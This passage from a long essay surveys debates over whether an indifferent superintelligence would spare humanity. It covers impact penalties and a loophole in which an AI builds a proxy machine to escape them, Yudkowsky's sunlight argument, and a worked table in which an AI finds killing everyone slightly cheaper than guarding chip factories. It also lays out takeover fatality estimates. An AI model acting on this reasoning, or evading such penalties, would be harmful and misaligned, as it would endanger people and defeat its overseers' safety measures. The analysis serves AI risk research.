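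This is a strong argument against inferring what AIs will want from the number of things they could want. It doesn't refute the region model, because that model assumes the agent is indifferent, regardless of whether anyone is likely to build such an agent.

### Penalties for side effects

If designers cannot list everything people value, they might try to stop an AI from changing things it has no need to change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show why this could work. Suppose two of the valley's ten units are factories, five are habitat and three are empty. If the AI must keep the habitat as it is, it can build only on the empty land. The value to people rises from 3.65 to 4.47, and every change that is an improvement by the AI's standard also benefits people. But the AI has to identify habitat as something to leave alone, and the designers couldn't give it a full list of what people value.

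*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), tries to do without the list. The designers give the AI its main task and also a set of other goals, which can be random. The AI doesn't pursue these other goals. It only estimates how well it *could* achieve them, and loses points for any action that changes its ability to do so. In state s, the adjusted reward for action a is

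R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / S) × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where R is the reward for the main task, Qᵢ(s, a) is how much the AI could still achieve of goal i after taking action a, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. S is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty on a sensible scale, and λ sets how cautious the AI is.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut by pushing a crate into a corner, where it will be stuck for good. Two other goals are each worth 10 if the robot does nothing, and pushing the crate reduces one of them to 4. The penalty is the loss of 6 divided by the total of 20, or 0.3, multiplied by λ. If λ is 2, the penalty is 0.6. The shortcut earns only 0.5 extra points, so the robot goes the long way round.

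The penalty uses the absolute value of each difference, so the AI loses points for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Money, computers and land are dangerous temptations because they help with almost any goal, as instrumental convergence describes. Seizing them would therefore change many of the Qᵢ at once, so an indifferent AI under this penalty has a reason to leave them alone even though it still doesn't care about their owners.

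In early experiments in small grid worlds, agents with the penalty could finish their task without trapping the crate or disabling an off-switch, even when the other goals were random. Later in 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli reported in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that the method also worked in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The agents completed their task and avoided many side effects with just one random extra goal. These worlds are still very simple, so the results are weak evidence about a superintelligence.

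Stuart Armstrong soon pointed out a weakness in the penalty, which tracks only what the AI itself can do. The AI might build a second machine to act on its behalf and then limit its own abilities. Its score for the other goals would hardly change, and the penalty would not restrict the second machine. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans concluded in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that penalties of this kind look promising for preventing some side effects but have important unsolved problems.

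One difficulty is that the formula compares the AI's actions with doing nothing, which it treats as the safe choice. An AI driving a car causes a crash if it does nothing, so the formula may penalise it for steering. Another difficulty is that the formula measures the AI's abilities and not people's. A person's death would affect the penalty only through goals that their survival happens to help or hinder, which may be a tiny share of the thousands of random goals. The designers could raise λ until even a tiny share mattered, but an AI that cautious might not do anything useful.

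## Would it go elsewhere and leave the Earth alone?

In the region model, an indifferent AI takes resources from the place where people live if it gets more out than it puts in. Someone could accept this and still think humans are safe, because a machine might have little use for the Earth. Zeljko Svedic, a Croatian entrepreneur whose company tests programming skills, made this case in a 2015 essay called "Singularity and the anthropocentric bias". His argument runs roughly as follows:

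1. Species come into conflict mostly because they compete for scarce resources, or because they act irrationally, against their own long-term survival.
2. A superintelligence would be much more rational than humans.
3. Computers need different conditions from humans, and space offers them better ones than the Earth does.
4. A superintelligence would therefore have no motive to take the Earth.

Svedic expected such a mind to easily settle deserts, the ocean depths or deep space. Polar cold is good for cooling, a vacuum for making electronics, and strong, constant sunlight for solar panels. Even a voyage of a few hundred years to a nearby star would be no problem for a mind that lives forever. The World of Weird Things blog post *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?*, published in the same month as the press coverage of the essay, summarises the route as the Arctic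 first and then the stars.

Other writers have expected AIs to leave the Earth. The physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, wrote that AIs, unlike humans, are adapted to living beyond the Earth. In a 2017 speech reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of modern neural networks, predicted that AIs would realise that most resources lie in space, outside our "thin film of biosphere", and would spread through the galaxy.

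### How well computers would do in space

Several companies now plan to put data centres in orbit, so the claim about habitats can be checked in practice. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) finds that a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times the energy of the same panel at a good site on the ground, because the orbiting panel is almost always in direct sunlight.

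Cooling is harder than the phrase "the cold of space" suggests. A vacuum carries no heat away, so a computer in space can lose heat only by radiating it. An ideal black panel at 27 °C radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each side. A data centre that used a gigawatt, about as much as a large power station produces, would need a panel of roughly 1.1 square kilometres. Forethought still considers this manageable and expects cooling hardware to make up only 2–5% of the total cost.

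The larger obstacles are launches and repairs. Launching a kilogram costs about $1,500, and that price would have to fall to around $100 for orbital data centres to cost the same as ordinary ones. Nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit, so Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre loses 9% of its computing power each year. Forethought expects orbit to hold little of the world's computing before 2030, but thinks much of the new capacity could go there during the 2030s.

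Svedic was probably right about energy. He was less convincing about the poles, where the cold comes with weak sunlight. Machines in orbit would also depend on the Earth for a long time. If an abandoned data centre there lost 9% of its computing power each year, it would have half left after a little over seven years. According to Elon University, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a company going bankrupt and leaving its research robots in space, where they become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". His robots could survive because they mined ore and built copies of themselves, neither of which today's satellites can do.

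### A treeline for machines

*The Limits to AIs*, an essay the chemist Ugo Bardi wrote with the chatbot Claude, gives a more careful version of Svedic's case. It starts with a 1934 experiment in which the biologist Georgii Gause put two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* into one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Bardi thinks humans and AIs would compete similarly for land, which people use to grow food and AIs would cover with solar panels. If the panels spread everywhere, nothing biological could survive.

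He hopes for something like the treeline on a mountain, above which grass grows without competition from trees. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live. They work badly in wet tropical forests, under monsoon clouds and at latitudes above about 60°. He estimates that 30–40% of the Earth's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. Because minerals are limited, AIs would put their panels where each one produces the most energy, first in deserts and then increasingly in space.

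Trees stop at the treeline because they cannot live above it, but a solar panel in Norway still produces some power, though less than one in the Sahara. An AI with enough materials might therefore use the poorer sites after filling the best ones. A shortage of minerals would slow this expansion, but it would also give the AI a reason to dig under forests it had no wish to cover with panels. Bardi expects AIs to mine whatever humans have left, after which a smaller human population would live with simpler technology and recycle the ruins. He ends by hoping that superior minds will be merciful, which an indifferent mind would not be.

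Living in different places doesn't prevent harm. Humans and whales don't compete for living space, yet whalers killed nearly three million whales in the 20th century. Presumably few of the whalers hated whales. They wanted oil and meat, which they could get without living in the sea.

### The replies in Motherboard

Jason Koebler, a journalist at Vice's technology site Motherboard, asked several people who had thought about superintelligence to comment on Svedic's essay. Lifeboat Foundation's *Archive for the ‘robotics/AI’ category* (2015) lists Koebler's article under its original title, "Will Superintelligent AI Ignore Humans Instead of Destroying Us?".

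Svedic had dismissed the paperclip maximizer, arguing that the Earth is probably not a very good place to make paperclips. Yudkowsky replied that this doesn't matter. The maximizer could make plenty of paperclips without touching the Earth, but it "always prefers to have one more paperclip", and the Earth's resources would let it make more. It would therefore prefer to turn the Earth into paperclips whatever had happened to the rest of the universe, unless doing so put other paperclips at risk.

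Yudkowsky added that people tend to picture a basically pleasant creature that craves paperclips and could relax once it had made a lot of them somewhere else. He suggested imagining a time machine that sends back a message about which choice leads to the most paperclips, and a maximizer that always makes that choice. Nothing in this procedure would lead it to stop at a reasonable number.

James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*, disputed the claim that machines need different things from humans. He said an AI would want the same resources, including "energy, elements, even cash". Barrat was talking about what machines consume, whereas Svedic's examples, such as cold and vacuum, are conditions in which computers run well. An AI could prefer different conditions from humans and still need the same resources.

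### The price of a little sunlight

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), which answers people who say the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. He imagined an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors to capture all its light. This structure is called a *Dyson sphere*, or a *Dyson swarm* if the collectors are separate. The AI would have to let a little sunlight through to keep the Earth alive.

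The amount of light involved follows from the Earth's radius r and its distance d from the Sun. At that distance, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc of area πr², so it receives

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d²

of the total. With r = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compared it with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which was then about $170 billion. The same fraction of that is $77.

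The people alive today could manage with far less. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. Sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, delivers 1,360 watts per square metre. Multiplying that by 4πd² gives a total solar output of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Humanity's 800 gigawatts are about two parts in 10¹⁵ of that, equivalent to a thirtieth of a cent from Arnault's fortune. Growing food in fields takes much more energy, because crops store only around 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, but an AI that wanted to feed people could presumably find a more efficient way.

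Both sides can use these numbers. Schmidhuber's speech cites the Earth's tiny share of sunlight as a reason for AIs to go elsewhere, and Svedic's supporters can add that an AI would hardly miss it. Yudkowsky agrees that it would hardly miss it, but argues that Arnault doesn't hand over $77 merely because he can afford to, and that an AI likewise wouldn't give up even a tiny share of sunlight for a purpose it has no interest in. The region model leads to the same conclusion, since the gain from taking the sunlight is minute but an indifferent AI loses nothing it values by taking it. Only an AI with at least slight concern for humans would have a reason to leave a gap for that sunlight.

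Yudkowsky also considers it unlikely that an AI would spare the Earth by accident. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them. There are far more things than that to buy, so he probably wouldn't buy any particular one.

### Is it really so cheap?

The $77 figure is a minimum. The Sun is much wider than the Earth, so the beam of light that reaches us narrows on the way. If the collectors were halfway between the two, a gap that left the whole Sun visible from the Earth would need a radius of about 350,000 kilometres. It would let through about five millionths of the Sun's light, worth about $930,000 of Arnault's money, and nearly all of that light would miss the Earth. The AI could recover most of it with more collectors beyond the Earth's orbit. The AI would also have to keep the gap in line with the Earth all year.

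An AI that spared the Earth would give up a larger share of the solar system's matter than of its sunlight. The Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, equivalent to $510,000 out of $170 billion. But most of the Sun is hydrogen, and an AI that wanted iron, silicon and aluminium would look first at rocky planets. The Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so it holds a large share of the solar system's easily reached rock.

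Gravity makes that rock hard to move. Lifting a kilogram from the Earth's surface out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules, compared with about 3 for the Moon. An AI building in space would therefore have good reason to use the Moon and asteroids first. This might give humans more time, but the Earth would still be worth something to the AI. Taking the whole planet apart would require about 2.2 × 10³² joules, which a complete Dyson swarm would collect in a week.

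### Would it want so much?

Yudkowsky admits that his argument assumes at least one superintelligence that wants all the sunlight it can get. He asks why they wouldn't all stop at a few gigawatts. His shorter answer is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call this a failure and build another one. Investors would probably also be disappointed in a robot that, like Bender, retired to a cave behind a waterfall.

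A harmless departure probably would not settle the matter, because people would keep building AIs until one stayed. This tells us less about what the AI that stayed would want. OpenAI would regard an AI that seized the Sun as a failure, just as it would one that left. Commercial pressure favours AIs that work hard on their assigned tasks, and such an AI would not necessarily want everything else as well.

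Yudkowsky thinks the two are connected, because training on harder problems makes a system more persistent in general. The chess program Stockfish fights for every pawn, although it has no passion for winning, and a version that let its opponent take a few would be more complicated to build. He also suggests that training could leave an AI with a hundred wants. If even one covers the whole world and has no limit, the AI can always satisfy it a little better with more energy. That would be enough to make it build a Dyson sphere, even if the other ninety-nine were modest.

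The last argument is plausible if an AI has wants about the state of the world in general. It fails if all its wants concern a particular job, such as finishing a translation by Friday. Whether training produces the first kind of want is an empirical question. The calculation about sunlight shows that a large solar system doesn't protect us from an AI with an unlimited appetite, but it doesn't show how likely such an AI is.

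### The early period and the late one

The Earth's share is one part in 2.2 billion only for an AI that can use the whole output of the Sun. Any AI will start on the Earth, in computers that people own, and it will rely on human power stations, chip factories and launch sites. If it can reach only the Earth, then sparing the Earth means giving up everything it could have, the equivalent of all $170 billion.

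World of Weird Things is critical of Yudkowsky and doubts that anyone will build such a superintelligence, but it reluctantly agrees with him on this point. It argues that an AI would need large amounts of space and energy, both of which people control, so an AI that didn't cooperate with us would be more likely to come into conflict with us than to go its own way.

Leaving would also take a lot of industry. In the slower of two scenarios that Forethought describes, putting about four gigawatts of computing into orbit takes 1,095 flights of SpaceX's giant Starship rocket, or about 270 per gigawatt. Unlike the minds in fiction, a real superintelligence that only wanted to leave would first have to get rockets, fuel and metal from Earth.

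In 2023 Soares, who co-wrote the paper on the region model, applied its reasoning to the Sun and the living world, and argued that an AI could harvest both. He thinks the living world contains more energy than it takes to collect, and that extra energy early on would let an AI build probes sooner and reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

The energy in living things is possible to estimate. They contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, which corresponds to roughly 1,100 billion tonnes of dry matter. Burning a kilogram of dry plant matter releases about 18 megajoules, so the total is about 2 × 10²² joules. How much this is worth depends on what else the AI can use:

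| Source of power | Time it takes to supply 2 × 10²² joules |
|---|---|
| Humanity's present energy use (about 2 × 10¹³ watts) | About 30 years |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | About 32 hours |
| The whole output of the Sun | About 0.05 milliseconds |

The living world is a large store of fuel for an AI with no more industry than humanity has today, but a negligible one for an AI with a Dyson swarm.

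Even early on, the land under a forest is likely to be worth more to an AI than the wood. Soares recalled that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on it, though he warned that he had not checked the figure for years. The estimate above gives about eight times for land. If a power station converts 40% of the wood's energy to electricity and a solar panel converts 20% of the sunlight, a panel on the same ground overtakes the wood in under three weeks. An AI that saw no value in forests would therefore have a reason to clear them for solar panels, even if it might not bother to burn the wood.

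The early period could be long or short, depending on how fast energy use grows. In *The future of growth*, Vinding cites a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that human energy use keeps growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. To meet that demand, solar panels would have to cover all the land in less than 350 years and the whole planet, oceans included, in 400. Energy use would grow 10,000-fold over those 400 years. If an economy of AIs doubled its energy use every year, it would reach the same increase in a little over 13 years.

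After that, an AI would have to look beyond the Earth, and *On Eating the Sun* argues that it would soon turn to the Sun, which contains most of the mass within four light-years. The essay gives 10,000 years as a cautious upper limit on how long machines will take to convert at least half of the Sun. It also suggests that using up the Earth would probably provide more than enough computing power to work out how to do this. If several AIs were competing, each would have a strong incentive to hurry. The Sun's greater resources would therefore make the Earth more useful at first, as a means of reaching them.

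A swarm of collectors might not need the Earth's material. A reader of the Forethought newsletter points to a 2013 paper by Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which machines take Mercury apart to build such a swarm over about three decades. An AI that followed this plan might leave the Earth's surface almost untouched while it worked.

### Heat and darkness

Even then, people could die of its side effects. Almost all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, and a planet gets rid of heat by radiating it into space. The power that a warm body radiates grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature T, so if the Earth has to shed power P₂ instead of P₁, its temperature changes by a factor of

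(P₂ / P₁)^(1/4)

The Earth now absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Suppose machines on the surface added another 10% from fusion reactors, or from power beamed down from space. Temperature scales with the fourth root of the heat the Earth must radiate, so the average surface temperature would rise by a factor of 1.1^(1/4), or about 1.024. That is a warming of about 7 °C, from 288 to 295 kelvin. This rough estimate leaves out changes in clouds, ice and water vapour. The added power would be about 600 times humanity's present energy use, a level that yearly doubling would reach in a little over nine years. Ground-based solar panels would add much less heat, since the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

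Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also discusses the idea that an AI would leave us alone, according to its companion web page, *Resources for Chapter 5*. A review in *The Listener* describes two of the possibilities in the book. A superintelligence could boil the oceans dry by using them as coolant, or leave the Earth in darkness behind a Dyson swarm. Boiling away the oceans would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight in about 670 years. An AI would need an enormous source of power to do it quickly, and the heat would kill people long before the oceans were gone.

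A simpler danger is the loss of sunlight. Soares expects the living world to freeze once an AI has enclosed the Sun with solar collectors, though this depends on where the collectors send their waste heat. If they lay inside the Earth's orbit and radiated heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared. The planet might stay warm, but crops would fail because plants can't use infrared for photosynthesis. If the collectors directed their heat away from the Earth, blocking just 10% of our sunlight would cool the surface by about 7 °C on the same rough formula, which is slightly more than the difference between today's climate and the coldest part of the last ice age. An AI could therefore end farming on the Earth even if it moved to space, as Svedic hoped, and never came back.

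## Reasons to spare, trade with or remove humans

The arguments about land and sunlight depend only on people being in the way, so they would apply equally to a forest. Unlike a forest, people can build machines, work for pay and make agreements, and they may be interesting to study. A superintelligence could therefore have reasons to spare them or get rid of them that have nothing to do with the atoms in their bodies. Some of these reasons would apply to an AI strictly indifferent to humans. Others require it to care about humans at least slightly, and people who offer those as reassurance do not always say so.

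### People who could build a rival

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that a truly indifferent AI would destroy life on Earth. One reason is the energy it could take. Another is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be able to challenge the first even if humanity alone could not. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to protect everything it owns against whatever they build next. It could watch them instead, but they would keep trying to outwit the watchers.

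An AI with no opinion about human welfare can still see that a rival might take half of what it wants, so this argument is consistent with the assumption of full indifference.

Svedic, by contrast, argues that human attempts to control the AI would create the conflict. Lem's Hussites fit his view, since Annie seems to have ignored them until they sent the truck. Soares and Svedic both expect the AI to respond to what people might do to it, but Svedic thinks people can remove the danger by leaving it alone.

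Nobody can make that promise on behalf of eight billion people and their descendants. The AI would also have to consider what people can do, whatever they say they intend. A company that builds a second superintelligence to run its accounts isn't attacking the first, but the two may still compete for power stations. Svedic's advice would remove one cause of conflict but not this one.

Stopping people from building a rival doesn't obviously require killing them. At present, the most capable AI systems need advanced chips and large data centres, which are hard to hide. Suppose an AI expects a score of 1,000,000 if nobody opposes it, and sees a 10% chance that people will build a rival that takes half. It has three options:

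| Option | Cost of carrying it out | Expected loss to a rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people free | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Guard the chip factories and data centres | 20 | 0.5 | 20.5 |
| Kill everyone | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Guarding the factories would remove almost all the danger, but the AI still kills everyone because that gains it another 5.5 points in a million. If people fought back and raised the AI's losses in killing them from 15 to 25, it would guard the factories instead.

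Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued in the first comment under Soares's post that guarding against humans would be trivial for a very powerful AI. He thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could do it with much less than a trillionth of its resources and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Another commenter added that several superintelligent police officers for each human would use little energy compared with the human's own body. These are good reasons to think that guarding people would take few resources. But a strictly indifferent AI wouldn't use even a tiny amount of extra resources to spare people, just as it wouldn't leave them a little sunlight.

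Both options would take a lot of a weaker AI's resources. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks weaker AIs would probably kill more people while taking power, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning otherwise. A commenter on the piece argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs. Once robots could run its infrastructure, it could release an engineered virus to make the rest of its plan much simpler.

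Greenblatt replied that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that killing people early would provoke a stronger response when the AI could instead be gaining power quietly. Others in the discussion answered that coup leaders usually want a population to rule and foreign countries to trade with, whereas an AI with robots would need neither. The comparison with coups therefore seems most useful for the period before the AI has robots, when killing the people who run the power stations would soon cut off its electricity. Once the AI no longer needs people, how dangerous they are to it depends on how far ahead of them it is.

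### Ants, wages and horses

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued in "We Don't Trade With Ants" (2023) that ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning pipes or keeping other insects off crops, and that we don't hire them mainly because we can't talk to them. People who doubt that a superintelligence would bargain with humans often point out that we don't trade with ants. But an AI could talk to us, so this is weak evidence about whether it would trade with us.

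Economists have a standard explanation of why a weak partner may still be worth having. Suppose an AI and a human can each spend an hour making machine parts or doing repairs:

| | Parts per hour | Repairs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 |
| Human | 1 | 2 |

The AI is better at both jobs. But a repair takes the AI as long as making two parts, while it takes the human only as long as making half a part. The human therefore has a *comparative advantage* in repairs, meaning that she gives up fewer parts for each repair than the AI does. Suppose they agree to trade one part for each repair. In an hour the human does two repairs and receives two parts, twice as many as she could have made herself. The AI uses the time it saves to make four parts, gives her two and keeps two.

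Both sides gain from trade, even if the AI doesn't care about the human at all. The same full indifference is assumed in the example of the clinic at the copper mine.

The AI's gain is small, however, and may easily disappear. The AI could make its two extra parts in 72 seconds, so it gains nothing if explaining and checking the work takes longer than that. The human can earn at most four parts an hour, because the AI does better to do a repair itself than to pay more than two parts for it. If food and shelter cost five, she can't live on her wages, even though each exchange leaves both sides better off.

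Comparative advantage also assumes that each side keeps what it owns. Suppose the AI could make ten parts with the land, food and energy that the human uses in that hour. It would gain two parts by trading with her and ten by taking her resources, so an indifferent AI would take them if it could get away with it.

Soares makes the same point about people's bodies. In his view, a sufficiently capable AI stops trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into better trading partners, or into drones it doesn't have to pay. He thinks people keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the material in a cow into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat, he thinks the cow population might collapse.

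Soares also mentions horses, whose numbers fell after the arrival of the car. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts in 1960, and may have kept a comparative advantage in some kinds of haulage, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. This example is more persuasive than the one about atoms because it requires the AI to have only cheap robots, not extraordinary technology. He adds that many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around, which is an example of concern rather than trade.

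Unlike horses, humans own property. If some authority protected that property, they could live on rent after their labour had lost its value, but the protection would last only as long as those enforcing it had a reason to include humans. One commenter under Soares's post objected that he wrote as if a single AI would rule the world, and said that several AIs might trade with humans as well as with one another. That could lead to laws that protect everyone, or to agreements among the AIs that leave humans out. Another commenter compared the AIs to colonial powers, which fought each other constantly and still conquered other peoples.

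### Buyers somewhere else

An AI might also keep humans because somebody else would pay for them. In his comment on Soares's post, Christiano suggests that humans could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and could give resources to those that behave kindly. An AI that had really won could not be certain that it wasn't in such a test. Suppose sparing people would use a billionth of its resources. It would expect to gain by sparing them if

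p × r > 10⁻⁹

where p is the probability that it is in a test and r is the reward, as a share of the resources it would otherwise have. With p at one in a million and r at 1%, the left-hand side is 10⁻⁸, ten times more than the AI needs. Aliens might play a similar part if they wanted humans to survive and could offer the AI something in return.

This kind of trade would work on a strictly indifferent AI, but it requires someone else who cares about humans and is willing to give the AI something in return. It also has the weakness of Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists. As one participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes put it, the wager has to account for several gods who want different things. Some buyers might prefer stored human minds to a living society, and storing minds would also let the AI trade with the widest range of buyers.

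Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But he says that people who ask why an AI would kill us want to know why it wouldn't leave us alone, trade with us or care about us in particular. Most of them would probably consider the sale of their brain states a poor substitute.

### How much concern would be enough?

Near the end of his post, Soares responds to the expectation that an AI will care about humans "at least a tiny bit". He says that making a very capable AI care even that much, after it has thought its goals through, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem, which is getting an AI to want what its makers intend. He refers readers to the orthogonality thesis and the idea that human values are fragile, so that small errors in specifying them can ruin the result, for his reasons.

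Christiano thought Soares had overlooked the real point of disagreement. He guessed that an AI could increase its resources by only a billionth to a trillionth by killing humans. Sparing them would mainly slow the AI down, because developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by about a month. If the AI would lose so little by sparing humans, even a tiny preference for or against their survival would outweigh the gain from taking more.

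Christiano added that humanity would spend far more than a trillionth of its resources, or about $100 a year in total, on all sorts of goals. People protect the environment, treat fictional characters well, and respect gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects most minds to have similarly messy preferences. He could see himself lowering his estimate of the chance that an AI cares a little to 50%, but not to 10%.

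Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought the most likely causes were wars between powerful AIs, weaker AIs killing people to win, and AIs with preferences that conflict with human survival, such as a desire to turn the Earth into a giant data centre. He thought an AI that didn't care about us at all might also kill us for resources, but that this was less likely than any of the other causes.

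Soares replied that he had only meant to explain what an utterly indifferent AI would do, so he and Christiano agree on much of the argument about indifference. Christiano's case for human survival drops the assumption that the AI is indifferent, and Soares doubts that dropping it is justified.

### A small weight and a small share

Slight concern can take two forms, which behave very differently when an AI becomes rich. Let A be the resources the AI would have if it let people die, and suppose that sparing them uses a billionth of A. An AI with the first form adds a fixed bonus c to its score if humans survive, so it spares them if

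c > A / 10⁹

The right-hand side grows as the AI learns how much it could own, and eventually exceeds any fixed bonus. An AI with the second form multiplies its score by 1 + w if humans survive, so it spares them if w is greater than about a billionth, however large A is.

A commenter on Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* illustrated slight concern for humans with an AI that loses one point for each living human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. Killing everyone would lose it about eight billion points, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid doing so. Another commenter supposed that preserving the Earth would mean giving up one galaxy out of a billion. A galaxy like ours has about 100 billion stars, worth 10¹⁴ points to this AI. That is far more than it would lose by killing everyone, so it would kill them even though it cares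 about each person.

The same participant compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. Unless he gets tired of peaches, the shopper spends his whole fruit budget on them, rather than 1% of it on apples. On this view, slight concern for humans normally achieves nothing unless the AI has some extra feature, such as a taste for variety.

Greenblatt answered that he means concern of the second kind, and that people show it all the time. Few people would kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy, or kill aliens to take their belongings when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little. His critics said he was generalising from humans, the only example we have, and that an AI produced differently could have different desires. Both points are reasonable, so the question remains open. Christiano's argument about how little an AI would give up by sparing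 humans is strong if the AI would devote a share of its resources to them, but weak if it would devote only a fixed amount.

### Caring about the wrong thing

An AI can also care about something that only resembles human welfare. Soares considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans". He compared such an AI to people who want to protect nature but might, with enough power, change it deeply to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own taste. An AI that set out to preserve humanity might similarly end up preserving an altered copy that it preferred to the original.

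A companion page to his book with Yudkowsky, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, includes a parable on the same theme. An AI built to predict text becomes superintelligent, burns every human for fuel and fills galaxies with roughly human-shaped puppets. The puppets perform strange dances that satisfy drives the AI picked up in training, and no one is there to watch. The AI's final goal came from contact with people, but the AI does not care how any actual person fares.

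Full alignment requires an AI to care about the right thing and to care about it enough. Slight concern still requires the AI to care about the right thing. If that is the hard part, as the parable suggests, Soares is right that getting an AI to care slightly is nearly as difficult as getting it to care fully. But if training on human writing tends to give an AI a roughly correct idea of what people want and some inclination to respect it, slight concern would be much easier to get.

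An AI's small preferences can also conflict. Someone in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that if an AI acts on tiny motives, it may act on a tiny wish to make the Earth beautiful, or to maximise obedience to the law, and kill everyone in the process. Greenblatt replied that the AI could do such things to the planet and still keep people alive with few resources. In the notes, he warns that an AI with very slight concern for humans might boil the oceans while keeping them in a shelter, or might scan their brains and run them as software. He estimates that running people only as software might take around a trillionth of the AI's resources, and that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth, so an AI that wanted to use as few resources as possible would choose the software.

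### Putting numbers on survival

Greenblatt also guessed that if AIs that defied their developers' intentions seized practically all power, about half of everyone alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. His count of deaths includes people whom an AI changes drastically without their consent, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of it, but not people who agree to live on as software.

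| Cause | Chance that it kills a large fraction of people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but it kills 25% of people on average | 5% |

His last row applies only if industrial growth has not already killed everyone. If extinction has a 25% chance, and about 35% of people die on average in the other cases, the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

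The estimate for industrial growth depends heavily on AIs having at least a small motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt put the chance of such a motive at 85%, either because the AIs cared or because somebody else would pay them. He put the chance that it would fail at 20%, since the AIs might be too impatient to accept a delay, be too busy competing with each other, or never get round to it. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, which he rounded to 70%. The commenter with the example about stars put the chance of even a little concern at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% in the same formula gives 12%.

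Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic. In the discussion of his notes, he put the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough on their own to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive, and a 75% chance that trade with distant parties would persuade them to, provided they took such offers seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. His optimism therefore rests more on trade with unknown parties than on the AIs' kindness. Another participant put the chance that trade would save people from something like death below 50%, and would have put it below 1% if he had been more confident in his own reasoning.

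John Clark Levin thinks Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes between a superintelligence killing very few people and killing nearly everyone. He expects one of those two extremes, because humans who saw the oceans start to boil would fight, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He estimates a 63% chance that a superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a few survivors in something like a zoo. Those figures include cases where the AI never takes over. If it does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die.

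Levin's point about resistance also affects the argument about slight concern. An AI might care enough about humans to accept a month's delay but not enough to tolerate a war, which people might start if its factories threatened their lives. Greenblatt's three causes of death can therefore trigger one another.

None of these figures comes from observation. Greenblatt described his notes as low-effort and very speculative. A participant in the 2023 discussion under Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that AIs which took over would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to perhaps 20%. The estimates are mainly useful for showing which assumptions the result depends on. Greenblatt says that everyone would die if AIs had all the power, no motive to keep humans alive and nobody offering them anything in return for doing so.

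### Keeping humans as something to study

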